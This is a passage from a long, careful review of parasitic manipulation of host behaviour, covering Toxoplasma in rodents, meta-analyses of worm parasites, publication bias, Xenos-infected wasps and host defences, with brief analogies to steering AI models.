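*Toxoplasma gondii* can infect almost any warm-blooded animal, but it reproduces sexually only in the intestines of domestic and wild cats. An infected cat sheds oocysts, tiny tough capsules, in its faeces, and a rat or mouse swallows them with its food. The parasite first multiplies quickly and spreads through the rodent's body. Once the immune system brings it under control, it changes into a slow-growing form that lives in cysts inside brain and muscle cells, often for the rest of the host's life. If a cat eats the rodent, the parasite can reproduce sexually again. According to the American Society for Microbiology's *Toxoplasma Made Me Do It* (2026), the trigger is linoleic acid, a fatty acid that cats' guts, unlike those of other mammals, do not break down.

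A cat is the best destination for a rodent's *Toxoplasma* parasites, but not the only useful one. According to Vyas (2015), in *Mechanisms of Host Behavioral Change in Toxoplasma gondii Rodent Association*, parasites that reach a cat can exchange genes there, and their oocysts can infect plant-eating animals, which would not catch the parasite from meat. But *Toxoplasma* can also persist without cats, because it passes from mother to young and from prey to predator. Webster (2025), in *Who makes the decisions?*, describes a colony of rats in Oxford that had lived in an outdoor enclosure for about three years without direct contact with cats. About 35% of them had antibodies to the parasite, much the same as wild rats nearby.

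### Rats that approach cat urine

Laboratory rats avoid the smell of cat urine even if their ancestors have not met a cat for hundreds of generations. In an experiment published in 2000, Berdoy, Webster and Macdonald tested whether rats infected with Toxoplasma also avoid it. They put rats in outdoor pens two metres square, with a nest box in each corner. One box smelled of the rat's own bedding, one of cat urine and one of rabbit urine, and the fourth contained only fresh woodchips and water. They filmed the rats through ten-hour nights and scored the videos without knowing which rats were infected. Uninfected rats strongly avoided the corner with cat urine, while infected rats were, on average, attracted to it.

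In *Behavioral changes induced by Toxoplasma infection of rodents are highly specific* (2007), Vyas, Kim and colleagues repeated the test indoors with laboratory animals. They put bobcat urine and rabbit urine in opposite quarters of a round arena and compared how long each animal spent in the two. They also tried a cat-scented towel and collar, with clean ones for comparison.

| Animals and scent | Uninfected: share of time on the cat side | Infected: share of time on the cat side |
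|---|---|---|
| Male rats, bobcat urine | 35% | 61% |
| Male rats, cat-scented towel and collar | 6% | 8% |
| Female mice, bobcat urine | 14% | 44% |
| Female mice, cat collar | 41% | 76% |

An animal with no preference would score 50%. The infected rats scored 61%, but this overstates their attraction to bobcat urine. They spent 16.6% of the session in the quarter with bobcat urine, more than the uninfected rats' 10.4% but less than the 25% expected from random movement. Their score passed 50% largely because they spent much less time near the rabbit urine than the uninfected rats did (9.9% compared with 23.0%).

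Infected rats almost completely avoided the towel and collar, although this result comes from very few rats. Vyas and colleagues think rats found these items more aversive than the urine, so an infected rat that will explore a few drops of urine may still run from a cat.

The same study found little else wrong with the infected animals. The rats learned to fear a tone paired with electric shocks just as well as uninfected rats did, and they were no bolder in an open arena. They could also find a hidden platform in a water maze. The mice remained wary of food with an unfamiliar scent. Vyas and colleagues concluded that the parasite removes the fear of cat odours and leaves closely related kinds of fear intact.

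### When the parasite is gone

*Mice Infected with Low-Virulence Strains of Toxoplasma gondii Lose Their Innate Aversion* (Ingram, Goodrich and colleagues, 2013) reports that the change in behavior did not fade when the brain cysts disappeared, which suggests that the cysts were not continually producing it. The researchers infected male mice with either a fairly mild strain or a normally lethal one that had lost the genes responsible for its virulence. Three weeks, two months and four months later, they put each mouse in a dark enclosure for an hour, with a dish of bobcat or rabbit urine at one end.

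Uninfected mice avoided the bobcat urine. Mice infected with either strain did not avoid it at any of the three times, without exception among the ten mice in each group. They could still smell, since they found a buried biscuit about as quickly as uninfected mice. Yet after the last test, the researchers detected no parasites in the brains of mice given the weakened strain, and the number of immune cells there was normal.

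The researchers tested only a tenth of each brain for parasite DNA, so they could have missed a few parasites. But parasites too scarce to detect would not easily explain a complete loss of aversion. The infection had probably made a lasting change within the first three weeks. In separate mice, the researchers found the weakened parasite in some brains during that period, along with a brief rise in the immune cells that fight it.

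The change in the mouse's fear lasted at least four months, whereas jewel wasp venom wears off within days if no larva eats the cockroach. Because the parasite was no longer in the brain, it could not have been using feedback to monitor the mouse's fear and correct it.

### A general loss of fear

*Neuroinflammation-Associated Aspecific Manipulation of Mouse Predator Fear by Toxoplasma gondii* (Boillat, Hammoudi and colleagues, 2020) reports a much wider set of tests on male mice and concludes that the specific loss of cat fear is a "myth". Infected mice spent more time on the exposed arms of a raised maze and kept exploring new places after uninfected mice had lost interest. When a researcher put a gloved hand in the cage, uninfected mice tried to bury it or rattled their tails, while infected mice walked up and touched it.

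In one test, each mouse could choose between its own bedding and bobcat, fox and guinea pig urine. Infected mice left their own bedding more readily than uninfected mice and spent more time investigating the fox and guinea pig urine, but not the bobcat urine. This is weaker evidence against an effect specific to cats than it appears, because the uninfected mice investigated all three urines about equally and so showed no particular fear of bobcats that an infection could have removed.

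The test with a live predator is more convincing. Rats kill mice, but *Toxoplasma* cannot reproduce sexually in a rat. The researchers placed an anaesthetised rat in the open half of an arena. Uninfected mice stayed in the sheltered half, while infected mice came out more often. Before the rat was there, the two groups spent similar amounts of time in the open, so general restlessness does not explain the difference.

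The mice with the most cysts showed the largest changes in behaviour. They also had more inflammatory signalling molecules in the blood and, judging by gene activity, in the brain. Mice infected with mutant parasites that formed few cysts behaved like uninfected mice or fell in between. One of these mutants could still release its usual proteins into the host's cells, which suggests those proteins are not enough without a heavy infection. But because cyst numbers, inflammation and behavioural changes all increased together, Boillat and colleagues could not fully separate the effects of cysts from those of inflammation.

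The gut parasite *Eimeria vermiformis* also makes mice less wary of predators. It never enters the brain and needs no second host, so it gains no obvious benefit when a cat eats the mouse. At least some loss of fear can evidently be a by-product of infection.

### How specific is the effect?

Tong, Pavey and colleagues (2021), in *Behavioral biology of Toxoplasma gondii infection*, attribute much of the disagreement to researchers' choice of animals and parasite strains. Rats resist *Toxoplasma* well and seldom look ill. Many laboratory mice become seriously sick, particularly with virulent strains, and their behaviour changes in many ways. On this view, Vyas and colleagues found a narrow effect because their animals were healthy, and Boillat and colleagues found a broad one because theirs had inflamed brains.

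This explains only some of the results. Both teams used strains from the same broad lineage, type II, and Vyas and colleagues found a narrow effect in mice as well as rats. Even rats show changes unrelated to cat odour. Webster's infected wild rats were more active than uninfected ones and less cautious about new food and new objects. Vyas and colleagues found neither effect in their laboratory animals, and suggested that wild and laboratory animals may differ.

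Webster makes a good case that the rats were not simply ill. Other parasites carried by the same wild rats did not have these effects, and infected males kept their social rank and mated as often as uninfected ones. She also lists experiments in which infection did not change rats' responses to the urine of dogs, mink or foxes. In another, infected rats preferred the urine of cheetahs and pumas to that of domestic cats. Much of the work comes from her own group, but if these results hold up, a general loss of fear cannot fully explain the rats' behaviour.

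These findings have not replicated consistently. *Latent Toxoplasmosis Effects on Rodents and Humans* (Johnson and Koshy, 2020) describes studies in which infected rodents moved more, less or as much as usual, and several in which they feared cat urine normally. One study found poor memory in mice infected with one type II strain but not in those infected with another, although the two strains differ in less than 0.5% of their DNA. Effects this sensitive to small differences are hard to reconcile with precise control of a single fear. The most defensible interpretation is that infection often makes rodents bolder and, in some healthy rats, may further change their response to cats.

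### Dopamine, hormones and inflammation

The best-known explanation involves dopamine, which helps regulate movement and motivation. *Toxoplasma* has two genes for an enzyme that makes L-DOPA, the molecule from which cells make dopamine. Haloperidol, a drug that blocks dopamine receptors, prevents the behavioural change in infected rats. But haloperidol also acts against the parasite, so this result does not prove that dopamine is responsible.

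Researchers ran a more direct test by deleting one of the two genes. Johnson and Koshy cite three studies in which mice infected with the altered parasites showed the same changes in behaviour or brain chemistry as mice infected with normal parasites, and they write that these studies "laid this theory to rest". Calvo-Urbano, Kaushik and colleagues disagree in *The role of parasite-produced dopamine in Toxoplasma gondii-altered host behaviour* (2025), because the second gene was still intact and could have supplied the enzyme.

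They also did the opposite, engineering parasites to make extra enzyme. They compared 85 rats in five groups: uninfected rats, rats with unmodified parasites, and rats with one of three engineered strains that made a normal, medium or high amount of the enzyme. Each rat spent two and a half hours in a pen with four scented corners, as in the 2000 experiment. Among the engineered strains, the more enzyme the parasites made, the more time the rats spent near the cat urine. This pattern did not clearly differ between male and female rats.

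The result is less decisive than this trend suggests. Unmodified parasites make only a normal amount of the enzyme, yet they changed the rats' behaviour more than any of the engineered strains did. Calvo-Urbano and colleagues think the engineering weakened the parasites, which is plausible, but it means that something other than the enzyme strongly affects the outcome. They also excluded one rat from the engineered group with normal enzyme levels because it spent over 95% of its time near the cat urine. Including it substantially raises that group's average and makes the trend less regular. The distance rats moved near the cat urine also tended to increase with the enzyme, and no rats were excluded from that analysis. The researchers did not measure dopamine in the rats' brains. They conclude that the enzyme contributes to the change but may not be sufficient for it.

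Hormones may matter more in males. Tong and colleagues describe work in which *Toxoplasma* invaded the testes of rats and increased their testosterone, which reduces fear. Castration prevented the behavioural change, and infusing testosterone into the brain reproduced it. *Toxoplasma gondii as a Direct Cause of Reproductive Dysfunction*, a review from 2026, reports that testosterone alone made rodents more tolerant of risk, as infection did. Raising testosterone would be a simple way to affect a complex brain, since the host already has receptors for the hormone. But this cannot explain why infected females also lose their fear of cat urine.

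A related idea is that infected male rats respond to a cat's smell somewhat as they would to a female rat's. House, Vyas and Sapolsky (2011), in *Predator Cat Odors Activate Sexual Arousal Pathways in Brains*, found that infection changed activity in brain areas that rats need for defensive behaviour, and that cat odour also activated pathways involved in sexual arousal in infected rats. This would explain the attraction to cat odour, which a loss of fear alone does not. It doesn't explain how the infection causes the change.

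There is good experimental evidence, at least in mice, that inflammation causes the behavioural changes. Johnson and Koshy describe a study in which the drug guanabenz reduced both inflammation and the behavioural changes in two strains of mice, although the number of cysts fell in one strain and rose in the other. The behavioural changes were therefore linked to inflammation rather than to the number of cysts. It is harder to explain the mice that stayed fearless after the parasite and the inflammation had gone, unless brief inflammation can change the brain permanently. Nobody has tested this by preventing the early inflammation in mice given the weakened strain of the parasite.

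There is less evidence that cysts form in just the right place to change behavior. Vyas and colleagues found roughly twice as many cysts per unit of volume in the amygdala, which helps process fear, as in other areas. But the differences among the nine regions they examined were statistically significant only after they combined the regions into three groups. Boillat and colleagues later mapped cysts throughout the brains of five mice, assigning the cysts to more than 550 regions. Cysts were most concentrated in the cortex, the brain's outer layer, and their pattern varied greatly from one mouse to the next. If each mouse has cysts in different places, their location is unlikely to explain a change that the mice share.

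### Do cats catch more infected rodents?

Manipulation should lead cats to eat more infected rodents, but Tong and colleagues wrote in 2021 that nobody knew whether it does. This is the most important gap in the evidence. Webster's group considered it unethical to let cats hunt the rats, so they used cat urine to simulate the threat of a cat.

Pardo Gil, Hegglin and colleagues (2023), in *High prevalence rates of Toxoplasma gondii in cat-hunted small mammals*, tested 157 small mammals caught by pet cats in Switzerland and compared the water voles among them with trapped water voles. They found the parasite's DNA in 7 of the 63 voles caught by cats and in none of the 48 caught in traps. A difference this large would be unlikely to arise by chance if the two groups were otherwise alike.

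But the two groups of voles came from different places and years. Of the 18 infected animals of all species, 16 came from one village, Finstersee, where none of the trapped voles had lived. Five of the 7 infected voles came from there. Without that village, the comparison is 2 infected voles out of 46 against none out of 48, and chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about a quarter of the time. The parasite may simply have been common in Finstersee. Both groups of voles carried a tapeworm that cats spread, which shows that cats lived in all the areas but not that *Toxoplasma* was equally common in them. A fairer test would use voles trapped in the same village and season in which the cats were hunting.

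### Wolves, hyenas and people

*Toxoplasma* also seems to make some larger animals bolder. The American Society for Microbiology reports that infected hyena cubs approach lions more closely than uninfected cubs and die more often as a result, and that infected wolves are more likely to become pack leaders. *Fallow deer approaching humans are more likely to be seropositive for Toxoplasma* reports a similar association between infection and boldness. A lion that ate an infected hyena could pass the parasite on, but lions often kill hyenas without eating them, and cats of any kind rarely eat wolves.

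These studies observed animals that were already infected, so boldness could be a cause of infection as well as a result. A wolf that takes more risks may come across more infected prey or cat faeces. Experiments on rodents avoid this problem because the researchers decide which animals to infect.

The same difficulty affects research on people, perhaps a third of whom carry the parasite. Laura Knoll, a microbiologist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, points out that people who like taking risks may be more willing to eat undercooked meat or drink unfiltered water. Also, most studies detect infection with antibody tests, which cannot distinguish a past infection from a current one.

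Schizophrenia has received the most attention. Johnson and Koshy describe an analysis of 42 studies in which the odds of schizophrenia were 1.81 times as high in people with antibodies to Toxoplasma as in people without. Adjusting for age and for journals' tendency to publish positive results reduced this to 1.43. At that ratio, if 1 in 100 uninfected people had schizophrenia, about 1.4 in 100 infected people would. By comparison, the odds are about nine times as high in people whose mother has schizophrenia. The odds of bipolar disorder were 1.26 times as high in infected people as in uninfected people. A combined analysis of seven studies found no link between infection and Parkinson's disease.

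Associations between infection and personality or risk-taking have held up poorly in a more representative group of people. Johnson and Koshy cite a birth cohort study, which followed people born at about the same time and looked at impulse control, personality and cognition. Only suicide remained significantly associated with infection. Tong and colleagues say some studies that follow people over time support a link with schizophrenia, but they also cite a birth cohort study that did not.

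Other results are mixed. In a study of more than 16,000 Danish women, those infected were more likely to become entrepreneurs, but another study found no significant link between infection and women's willingness to take financial risks. *Fatal Attraction Phenomenon in Humans* reports that infected men found the smell of cats more attractive than uninfected men did, while infected women found it less attractive than uninfected women did. If infection changes human behaviour, the effects on most people are probably small.

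### What a crude change can achieve

Cats hunt, and Webster notes that moving objects attract their attention much more than still ones. A rodent that is more active and less afraid can therefore be caught without the parasite steering it precisely towards a cat. A small increase in the chance of being caught, across a very large number of rodents, could be enough to benefit the parasite. Nobody has yet identified a parasite gene or effector responsible for the change in behaviour, so it is still uncertain how much of the change is manipulation and how much is a by-product.

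Changing a general tendency also affects how the animal behaves towards everything else. A bold mouse is easier prey for foxes and owls as well as cats. Boillat and colleagues argue that this could still help *Toxoplasma*, because other predators can become infected and pass it on. Most of the other harm falls on the host, and natural selection removes a side effect only if it makes the parasite less successful. People who make an AI model generally more cautious or obedient would have to find the side effects themselves.

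Selection can barely limit the damage a parasite does in hosts that rarely pass it on. Webster cites a study of California sea otters in which those with moderate or severe brain inflammation from *Toxoplasma* were 3.7 times as likely to be attacked by sharks. Getting into a shark does not help the parasite, but otters contribute too little to its reproduction for selection to act against this effect.

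## How often manipulation works across species, and how hosts resist it

The parasites in the last five sections are well known because their effects are striking, so they are a poor guide to how strongly parasites usually change behaviour. Meta-analyses, which combine the results of many studies, are a better guide. Most of their data come from helminths (parasitic worms) that must get from one host into the predator that eats it.

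### The average effect

*The Evolution and Ecology of Host Manipulation in Helminth Parasites* (Nina Hafer-Hahmann, University of Konstanz, February 2026) combines 1,635 measurements from 207 studies of parasitic worms. It converts each measurement to Cohen's *d*, the difference between the averages of infected and uninfected hosts divided by the standard deviation within the groups. A positive value means infection probably made hosts easier to catch.

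The effect depends heavily on the worm's age. A young worm cannot yet survive in the next host, so it dies if a predator eats its current host.

| Worms in the host | Average effect (*d*) | 95% interval | Studies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ready for the next host | 0.72 | 0.35 to 1.09 | 196 |
| Not yet ready | 0.08 | −0.32 to 0.44 | 49 |
| Changing from one stage to the other | 0.32 | −0.07 to 0.70 | 16 |
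| Both stages in one host | 0.74 | 0.36 to 1.12 | 11 |

An effect of 0.72 is fairly large for research on behaviour, but infected and uninfected hosts still overlap a lot. If the measurements follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen infected host would be more exposed to predators than a randomly chosen uninfected one about 70% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The jewel wasp's venom, which stopped nearly every cockroach from running away, has a much stronger effect than is typical.

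The average also measures more than manipulation. Researchers often disagree about which changes are by-products, so Hafer-Hahmann included any change that could plausibly help the worm reach its next host. In most of the studies, researchers measured the host's behaviour and inferred predation risk from it. In the 32 studies of mature worms that measured predation risk directly, the average effect was 1.04, with a wide interval of 0.31 to 1.82.

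Experimental infections had smaller effects than natural ones (0.47 compared with 0.85 for mature worms). Part of the natural effect may therefore arise because bolder or more active animals catch more worms. Wild hosts may also carry more worms, or other parasites as well.

*Magnitude and direction of parasite‐induced phenotypic alterations* (Fayard, Dechaume-Moncharmont and colleagues, 2020) covers only thorny-headed worms, a group whose common ancestor probably already manipulated its hosts. The average effect across 279 estimates was also moderate. Some of the largest changes were in hosts that came to approach something they normally avoid, such as light.

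The kind of worm and the kind of host poorly predict how strong the effect is. In Hafer-Hahmann's main analysis, the worms' evolutionary relationships explained 0.3% of the variation and the hosts' explained 2.8%, while 84% remained unexplained. This fits the findings on zombie-ant fungi, where relatedness poorly predicted which ants a fungus could control.

### What selective publication does to the numbers

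Journals tend to publish positive results more readily than negative ones, which can greatly inflate the average published effect. Suppose an infection has a small true effect, *d* = 0.2, and many research teams each compare 20 infected hosts with 20 uninfected ones. With samples that small, a result is statistically significant only if the measured *d* is at least about 0.64. Roughly one team in twelve would get such a result by luck. If journals published only those results, the average published effect would be about 0.8, four times the true one. If each team instead compared 200 infected hosts with 200 uninfected ones, the average would be just under 0.3.

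Selective publication therefore tends to make small studies report larger effects than big ones. Hafer-Hahmann found a strong pattern of this kind. The effect rose by about 0.15 for each increase of 0.1 in a study's standard error, a measure of its imprecision. For worms that were not yet ready for the next host, the trend was reversed, and small studies were more likely to report that infection protected the host. Theory predicts such protection, so we would expect this trend if researchers mainly published the results they had predicted.

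Part of the trend may have more innocent explanations. The formula for the standard error gives a higher value when *d* is large, and researchers may settle for a small sample when an effect is obvious. Hafer-Hahmann's model accounts for the standard error, but its averages probably describe a study of typical precision. If so, a very large study would find an effect smaller than 0.72, perhaps much smaller.

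Poulin (2000), in *Manipulation of host behaviour by parasites*, looked for a different sign of bias, a decline in reported effects over time. He suspected that early enthusiasm for manipulation had favoured dramatic results, and that sceptical findings became publishable only after critics spoke up around 1990. Across 137 comparisons of infected and uninfected hosts, later publications tended to report smaller effects (a correlation of −0.32 between effect size and year of publication).

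The decline was clear in the 107 comparisons where a predator had to eat the host for the parasite to spread (correlation −0.39). It was weaker and not statistically significant in the other 30, where the parasite did not obviously benefit from the change (−0.16). This difference could easily be chance, since a rough test of it gives a p-value of about 0.25. Poulin, though, thought it might mean that bias mainly affects studies whose researchers expect a particular result.

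Poulin also examined 14 estimates of how much infection increased predation by the right predator, which also shrank over time. All 14 were statistically significant, so a growing willingness to publish null results cannot explain the decline. The choice of parasite might explain it, because five of the first six estimates came from thorny-headed worms, which are unusually strong manipulators, but only one of the last eight did.

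Later meta-analyses, including those by Fayard and by Hafer-Hahmann, found no continuing decline. Reported effects seem to have stabilized, although a stable bias would produce the same pattern.

### Killifish and the birds that eat them

Birds eat California killifish about 30 times as often when the fish carry a brain fluke (section one), which has long been the textbook case of a large effect. Lafferty and Morris (1996) measured this in *Altered Behavior of Parasitized Killifish Increases Susceptibility to Predation*, using a field experiment with wild birds when nearly all such evidence came from the laboratory. Later accounts put the increase at 10 to 30 times. By comparison, in eight studies that Dobson reviewed in 1988, parasites raised predation on their hosts by 1.6 to 7.5 times.

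Lafferty (2008) adds that infected killifish behaved conspicuously, for example by jerking or darting to the surface, four times as often as uninfected ones. The more cysts a fish had on its brain, the more often it did so, which suggests that the fluke causes the behaviour. But these fish had caught the fluke naturally, so older or weaker fish might have had both more cysts and odder behaviour.

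The killifish is not a typical case. Poulin and Maure (2015), in *Host Manipulation by Parasites*, counted 138 pairings of worm and host that researchers had studied for manipulation. Researchers had tested the effect on predation in only 26 of them, and in the rest had assumed that the change in behaviour helps the worm. The share of studies that used experimental infections had also fallen, from about half in the 1990s to under 10% in the 2010s.

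### A piece of nylon that makes wasps leave home

A real change in behaviour that helps the parasite may still be a by-product of infection. Herbison, Lagrue and Poulin (2018) argue in *The missing link in parasite manipulation of host behaviour* that most research on mechanisms cannot distinguish manipulation from a by-product, because it shows that infected hosts have different body chemistry without tracing the difference to anything the parasite does.

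This remains a problem for newer methods. Li and Poulin (2025), in *Alteration of host gene and protein expression by manipulative parasites*, reviewed studies of gene and protein activity in 23 parasite-host pairs. In 17 of them, infection changed the activity of genes or proteins involved in signalling between neurons or in the growth and working of the nervous system. That category is very broad, and a sick animal's nervous system could well change without any manipulation. They found no other clear pattern shared by different parasites.

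The paper wasp *Polistes dominula* has become a test case for host manipulation, and popular accounts call wasps infected by the insect *Xenos vesparum* zombies. The parasite grows inside the wasp, and the adult female stays there with part of her body sticking out between the plates of the abdomen. Infected workers leave their nest, gather in groups where the parasites mate, and survive the winter. In spring they join established colonies, where the parasite's offspring can infect the young wasps.

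Philip Starks, a biologist at Tufts University, argues in *Zombies without puppeteers* (September 2026) that *Xenos* may not direct the behaviour of the wasps it infects. Some uninfected females also leave the nest early, gather, overwinter and later take over or join nests that others began. Gene activity in infected workers' brains is also closer to that of future queens. *Xenos* may therefore only have to trigger a set of behaviours the wasp already has, and the trigger could be as crude as an injury.

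As an illustration, Starks describes an old experiment from his laboratory. Students pushed a sterile nylon thread, 2 millimetres long, into the abdomens of worker wasps, roughly where a female *Xenos* would stick out. They did this to one worker from each of 13 nests, and anaesthetised and handled another from the same nest without piercing it. Six of the wasps with a thread deserted their nests, as did one of the others. Wasps with a thread also seemed to use less energy.

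Nylon releases no chemical signals, so if the result holds up, the first step of the "zombie" behaviour doesn't require them. But the numbers are small. The p-value for the desertions is 0.04 in the surviving notes, but the details of that test are lost, and Fisher's exact test on the same counts gives 0.07. Most of the raw data on energy use are also missing. The thread also cannot explain why infected wasps gather, overwinter and turn up at other nests months later, because nobody followed the wasps in the experiment that long.

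Starks treats the experiment as a source of hypotheses and proposes better experiments. Researchers could put the thread somewhere else in the abdomen, make the wound and leave nothing in it, or apply extracts of *Xenos* without making a wound. They could also check whether the change grows with the number of parasites. If injury is only a trigger, parasites beyond the first should add little to the change.

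The usual reply to the sceptics is that a by-product can evolve into manipulation, and Starks accepts this. If leaving the nest helps *Xenos*, any variant of the parasite that makes the wasp leave more reliably, or at a better time, will have more offspring. Natural selection would then be shaping the wasp's behaviour, even if the first step was an accident. The parasite could do this without a special chemical, by evolving to press on the right spot at the right time. That would be manipulation by the definition in section one, though its effect would still look much like that of a nylon thread.

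The fish tapeworm *Schistocephalus solidus* may be at an early point on this path. Hafer and Milinski (2015), in *An experimental conflict of interest between parasites reveals the mechanism*, concluded that the tapeworm changes the behaviour of sticklebacks simply by using up their energy, which leaves them hungry and more willing to take risks. The tapeworm benefits because it needs a bird to eat the stickleback, but it would have to take food from the fish anyway to grow.

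### Eaten by the wrong animal

Making a host easier to catch also helps predators in which the parasite cannot live. *How cunning is the puppet-master?* (Svensson, Eghbal and colleagues, 2022) found that tapeworm-infected fish appeared generally fearless, which should make them easier for other predators to catch too. Yet simple arithmetic shows that manipulation can benefit the parasite even if it attracts suitable and unsuitable predators equally.

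Let *a* be the rate at which the right predator eats hosts, *b* the rate at which wrong predators do, and *m* the rate at which hosts die of anything else. The parasite's chance of reaching its next host is then *a*/(*a* + *b* + *m*). If manipulation multiplies both kinds of predation by *k*, the chance becomes *ka*/(*ka* + *kb* + *m*). This is higher whenever *k* is greater than 1, because the host has less time to die of something else first. With *a* = 1, *b* = 3 and *m* = 6, the chance is 10% without manipulation and 19% if manipulation makes both kinds of predation five times as common.

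But the chance can never exceed *a*/(*a* + *b*), which is 25% in this example. To exceed that limit, the parasite has to affect the right predator more than the wrong ones. Crude manipulation helps the parasite most where hosts often die before anything eats them, and least where predators, especially wrong ones, already kill nearly all of them.

*Polymorphus minutus*, a thorny-headed worm that matures in ducks, appears to be crude in this sense. It lives in gammarids, small freshwater crustaceans. *Non-Specific Manipulation of Gammarid Behaviour by P. minutus Parasite Enhances Their Predation* reports that infected gammarids avoided the scent of mallards as strongly as uninfected ones and responded no differently to the scent of fish, but mallards still ate more of the infected ones. *Diplostomum pseudospathaceum*, an eye fluke of fish that matures in fish-eating birds, may be more selective.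 Earlier experiments suggested that it does not make its host easier for other fish to catch.

Pooled data do not show much selectivity. In Hafer-Hahmann's meta-analysis, the average effect was 0.63 with the right predator or a general sign of danger present, 0.47 with a wrong predator, and 0.29 with no predator. The intervals overlap widely, and only 20 studies used a wrong predator. Theory predicts weaker or more selective manipulation where wrong predators are common. Hafer-Hahmann had no direct measure of how common they were, and her rough substitutes for predation risk, such as the host's size and place in the food chain, did not clearly predict the strength of the effect.

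### Two tapeworms in one copepod

The tapeworm *Schistocephalus solidus* lives in a copepod, a tiny crustacean, before it reaches a stickleback. For about the first week and a half, the tapeworm cannot infect a fish, and the copepod moves less than usual, so a fish is less likely to eat it. Once the tapeworm can infect a fish, the copepod becomes active again. General sickness would not easily explain why the copepod becomes more active just when the tapeworm needs it to be eaten.

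Two tapeworms of different ages in the same copepod therefore need it to behave in opposite ways. Hafer and Milinski (2015), in *When parasites disagree*, gave laboratory-bred copepods one tapeworm and, a week later, gave some of them another. They used a device to drop the copepods' dish by 3 millimetres, imitating a failed predator attack, and then recorded how much each copepod moved. They started with 1,248 copepods, but many never caught the tapeworms. They could analyse 147, of which 18 carried tapeworms of both ages.

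Copepods with both a young and a mature tapeworm behaved as if only the mature one were there. Copepods with only a mature tapeworm were about as active as uninfected ones, so if the two effects had simply added up, copepods with both would have been as sluggish as those with only a young tapeworm. They were not, so the older tapeworm must somehow have cancelled the younger one's effect, which Hafer and Milinski call sabotage.

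The older tapeworm may have won because it was bigger, so in a second experiment the researchers put two young tapeworms in some copepods with an older one, since two can match its volume. They still concluded that the tapeworm ready to infect a fish wins such conflicts. Two such tapeworms of the same age made the copepod more active than one did, though the evidence for this was weaker (p-values of 0.049 and 0.026). Two young tapeworms did not strengthen each other's effect.

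Hafer and Milinski (2016), in *Inter- and intraspecific conflicts between parasites over host manipulation*, found a similar result with a roundworm, *Camallanus lacustris*, that also passes from copepods to fish. Once a roundworm was ready to infect a fish, it completely cancelled the effect of any younger roundworm or tapeworm. A mature tapeworm only partly cancelled the effect of a young roundworm.

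The pooled figures are consistent with this, since the average effect is nearly the same in hosts with both stages as in hosts with only mature worms. A young worm in the right host can therefore fail, even when it does what normally works, because another parasite is acting on the same animal.

### How a nervous system might defend itself

The cockroach's kicks (section two) keep venom out, but a host might also have defences inside its nervous system. In *Invisible Designers*, the psychologist Del Giudice (2019) argues that hundreds of millions of years of manipulation must have shaped how brains work. He says he aims to identify possible defences for further research, not to prove that any of them evolved to resist manipulation. He sorts them into four classes.

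| Countermeasure | Example | Cost to the host | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep parasites and their chemicals out of the brain | Blood-brain barrier | Energy to maintain it | Good that it blocks pathogens and chemicals, none that manipulation shaped it |
| Make manipulation expensive | Signals that need large doses or toxic molecules | The host must make the same molecules | Indirect |
| Make signals complex | Combinations of molecules, timed pulses | More parts that can fail | Mostly mathematical models |
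| Make behaviour robust | Backup circuits, feedback | Less flexible behaviour | Good that such mechanisms exist, little that parasites caused them |

The blood-brain barrier blocks microbes and also pumps out dopamine and other neurotransmitters, so a parasite elsewhere in the body cannot easily change behaviour by releasing them into the blood. The parasite that causes sleeping sickness still gets past the barrier, perhaps by the routes immune cells take. A related defence is the decoy, a molecule that looks like the one a microbe uses to enter cells but triggers an attack on the microbe. Human immune cells carry a well-studied decoy that works against disease-causing bacteria and fungi, and its gene is among the fastest-evolving in the human genome. But nobody has found a decoy that evolved to stop manipulation.

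A host can make manipulation harder by having fewer or less sensitive receptors, so that a signal needs more molecules to have the same effect. The host must then make more of its own signals too, but it is usually far larger than the parasite and can more easily spare the energy. Del Giudice suggests that dopamine may serve as a signal partly because it is toxic, which would make it risky for a parasite to produce. As he points out, most manipulators avoid making the signal themselves and instead get the host to make more of it or break it down more slowly. The jewel wasp is an exception, but it is not much smaller than a cockroach and injects its dopamine straight into the brain. This fits his idea, but a small parasite would save energy in the same way even if hosts had never evolved a defence.

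Complex signals can protect a host because a parasite must match several features of the signal to get its full effect. In the roundworm *C. elegans*, for example, full control of egg-laying takes both serotonin and a second molecule, so a parasite that released only serotonin would not get the full behaviour. Timing can matter too. Many hormones come in pulses, and a constant supply can have the opposite effect. For instance, a steady level of the hormone that starts the reproductive cycle in mammals shuts the cycle down. In a mathematical model of immune signals, making the signals more complex greatly increased the time that parasites needed to evolve a way to imitate them, in some cases exponentially.

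Hosts could also differ from one another in their signals, as people differ in their passwords. Microbes evolve quickly and might adapt to an individual host's signals while living in it. But when a parasite spreads by getting its host eaten, selection for better control acts only once per host, when a predator does or does not eat it. Variants that multiply inside the host before then don't do so because they steer it better. Del Giudice calls this defense speculative, and it would be hard to test because useful differences between hosts would look just like random ones.

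Robust behaviour continues despite interference. Backup circuits can take over a task, and feedback can return a disturbed signal to its normal level (some AI models also partly resist steering, as section ten describes). But stronger feedback makes behaviour less flexible. Hosts could also evolve to compensate in advance, for example with lower serotonin where a common parasite raises it, but their behaviour would then suffer whenever the parasite was absent. Many circuits depend on a few shared signals, such as dopamine and serotonin, so a parasite that can alter one of these signals can affect every circuit that depends on it.

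The most elaborate manipulation occurs in small animals such as ants and snails. Del Giudice thinks this is because small brains have little energy to spare for backups and complicated codes, whereas a large brain might be too complex for a parasite to work out. Injecting serotonin into gammarids reproduces the whole set of behaviours that some worms cause, but raising dopamine in rats doesn't make them approach cats. He also notes that there is no established case in humans of manipulation that evolved to benefit the parasite.

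If he is right, simple controllers should do worse as their targets become more complex. There is little evidence for this. Humans live long and rarely get eaten, so most of the parasites in this section would gain little from steering them. The killifish has a much bigger brain than a gammarid, yet the effect on it is one of the largest known. Hafer-Hahmann found that neither the host's size nor its broad type clearly predicted how strong the effect was. However, most of the hosts in her data were arthropods, and she measured how strong the changes were, not how elaborate.

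### Breeding copepods that resist

There is direct evidence that some hosts resist manipulation. *Behavior out of control*, a 2019 paper also by Hafer-Hahmann, describes a comparison of gammarids from different places. When infected with a thorny-headed worm, those whose ancestors had lived with it changed their behaviour less than those from a population new to it. In a wasp whose virus makes it lay eggs in already occupied hosts, resistance to this manipulation is partly inherited. Neither result shows which kind of defence is responsible.

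Hafer-Hahmann then tried to breed resistance in copepods. She measured how much each infected male's activity increased once its tapeworm was ready to infect a fish, with a larger increase meaning stronger manipulation. She bred one line from the third of males with the smallest increases, another from the third with the largest, and a control line from males chosen at random. She repeated this for three generations, always using tapeworms from the same unselected stock.

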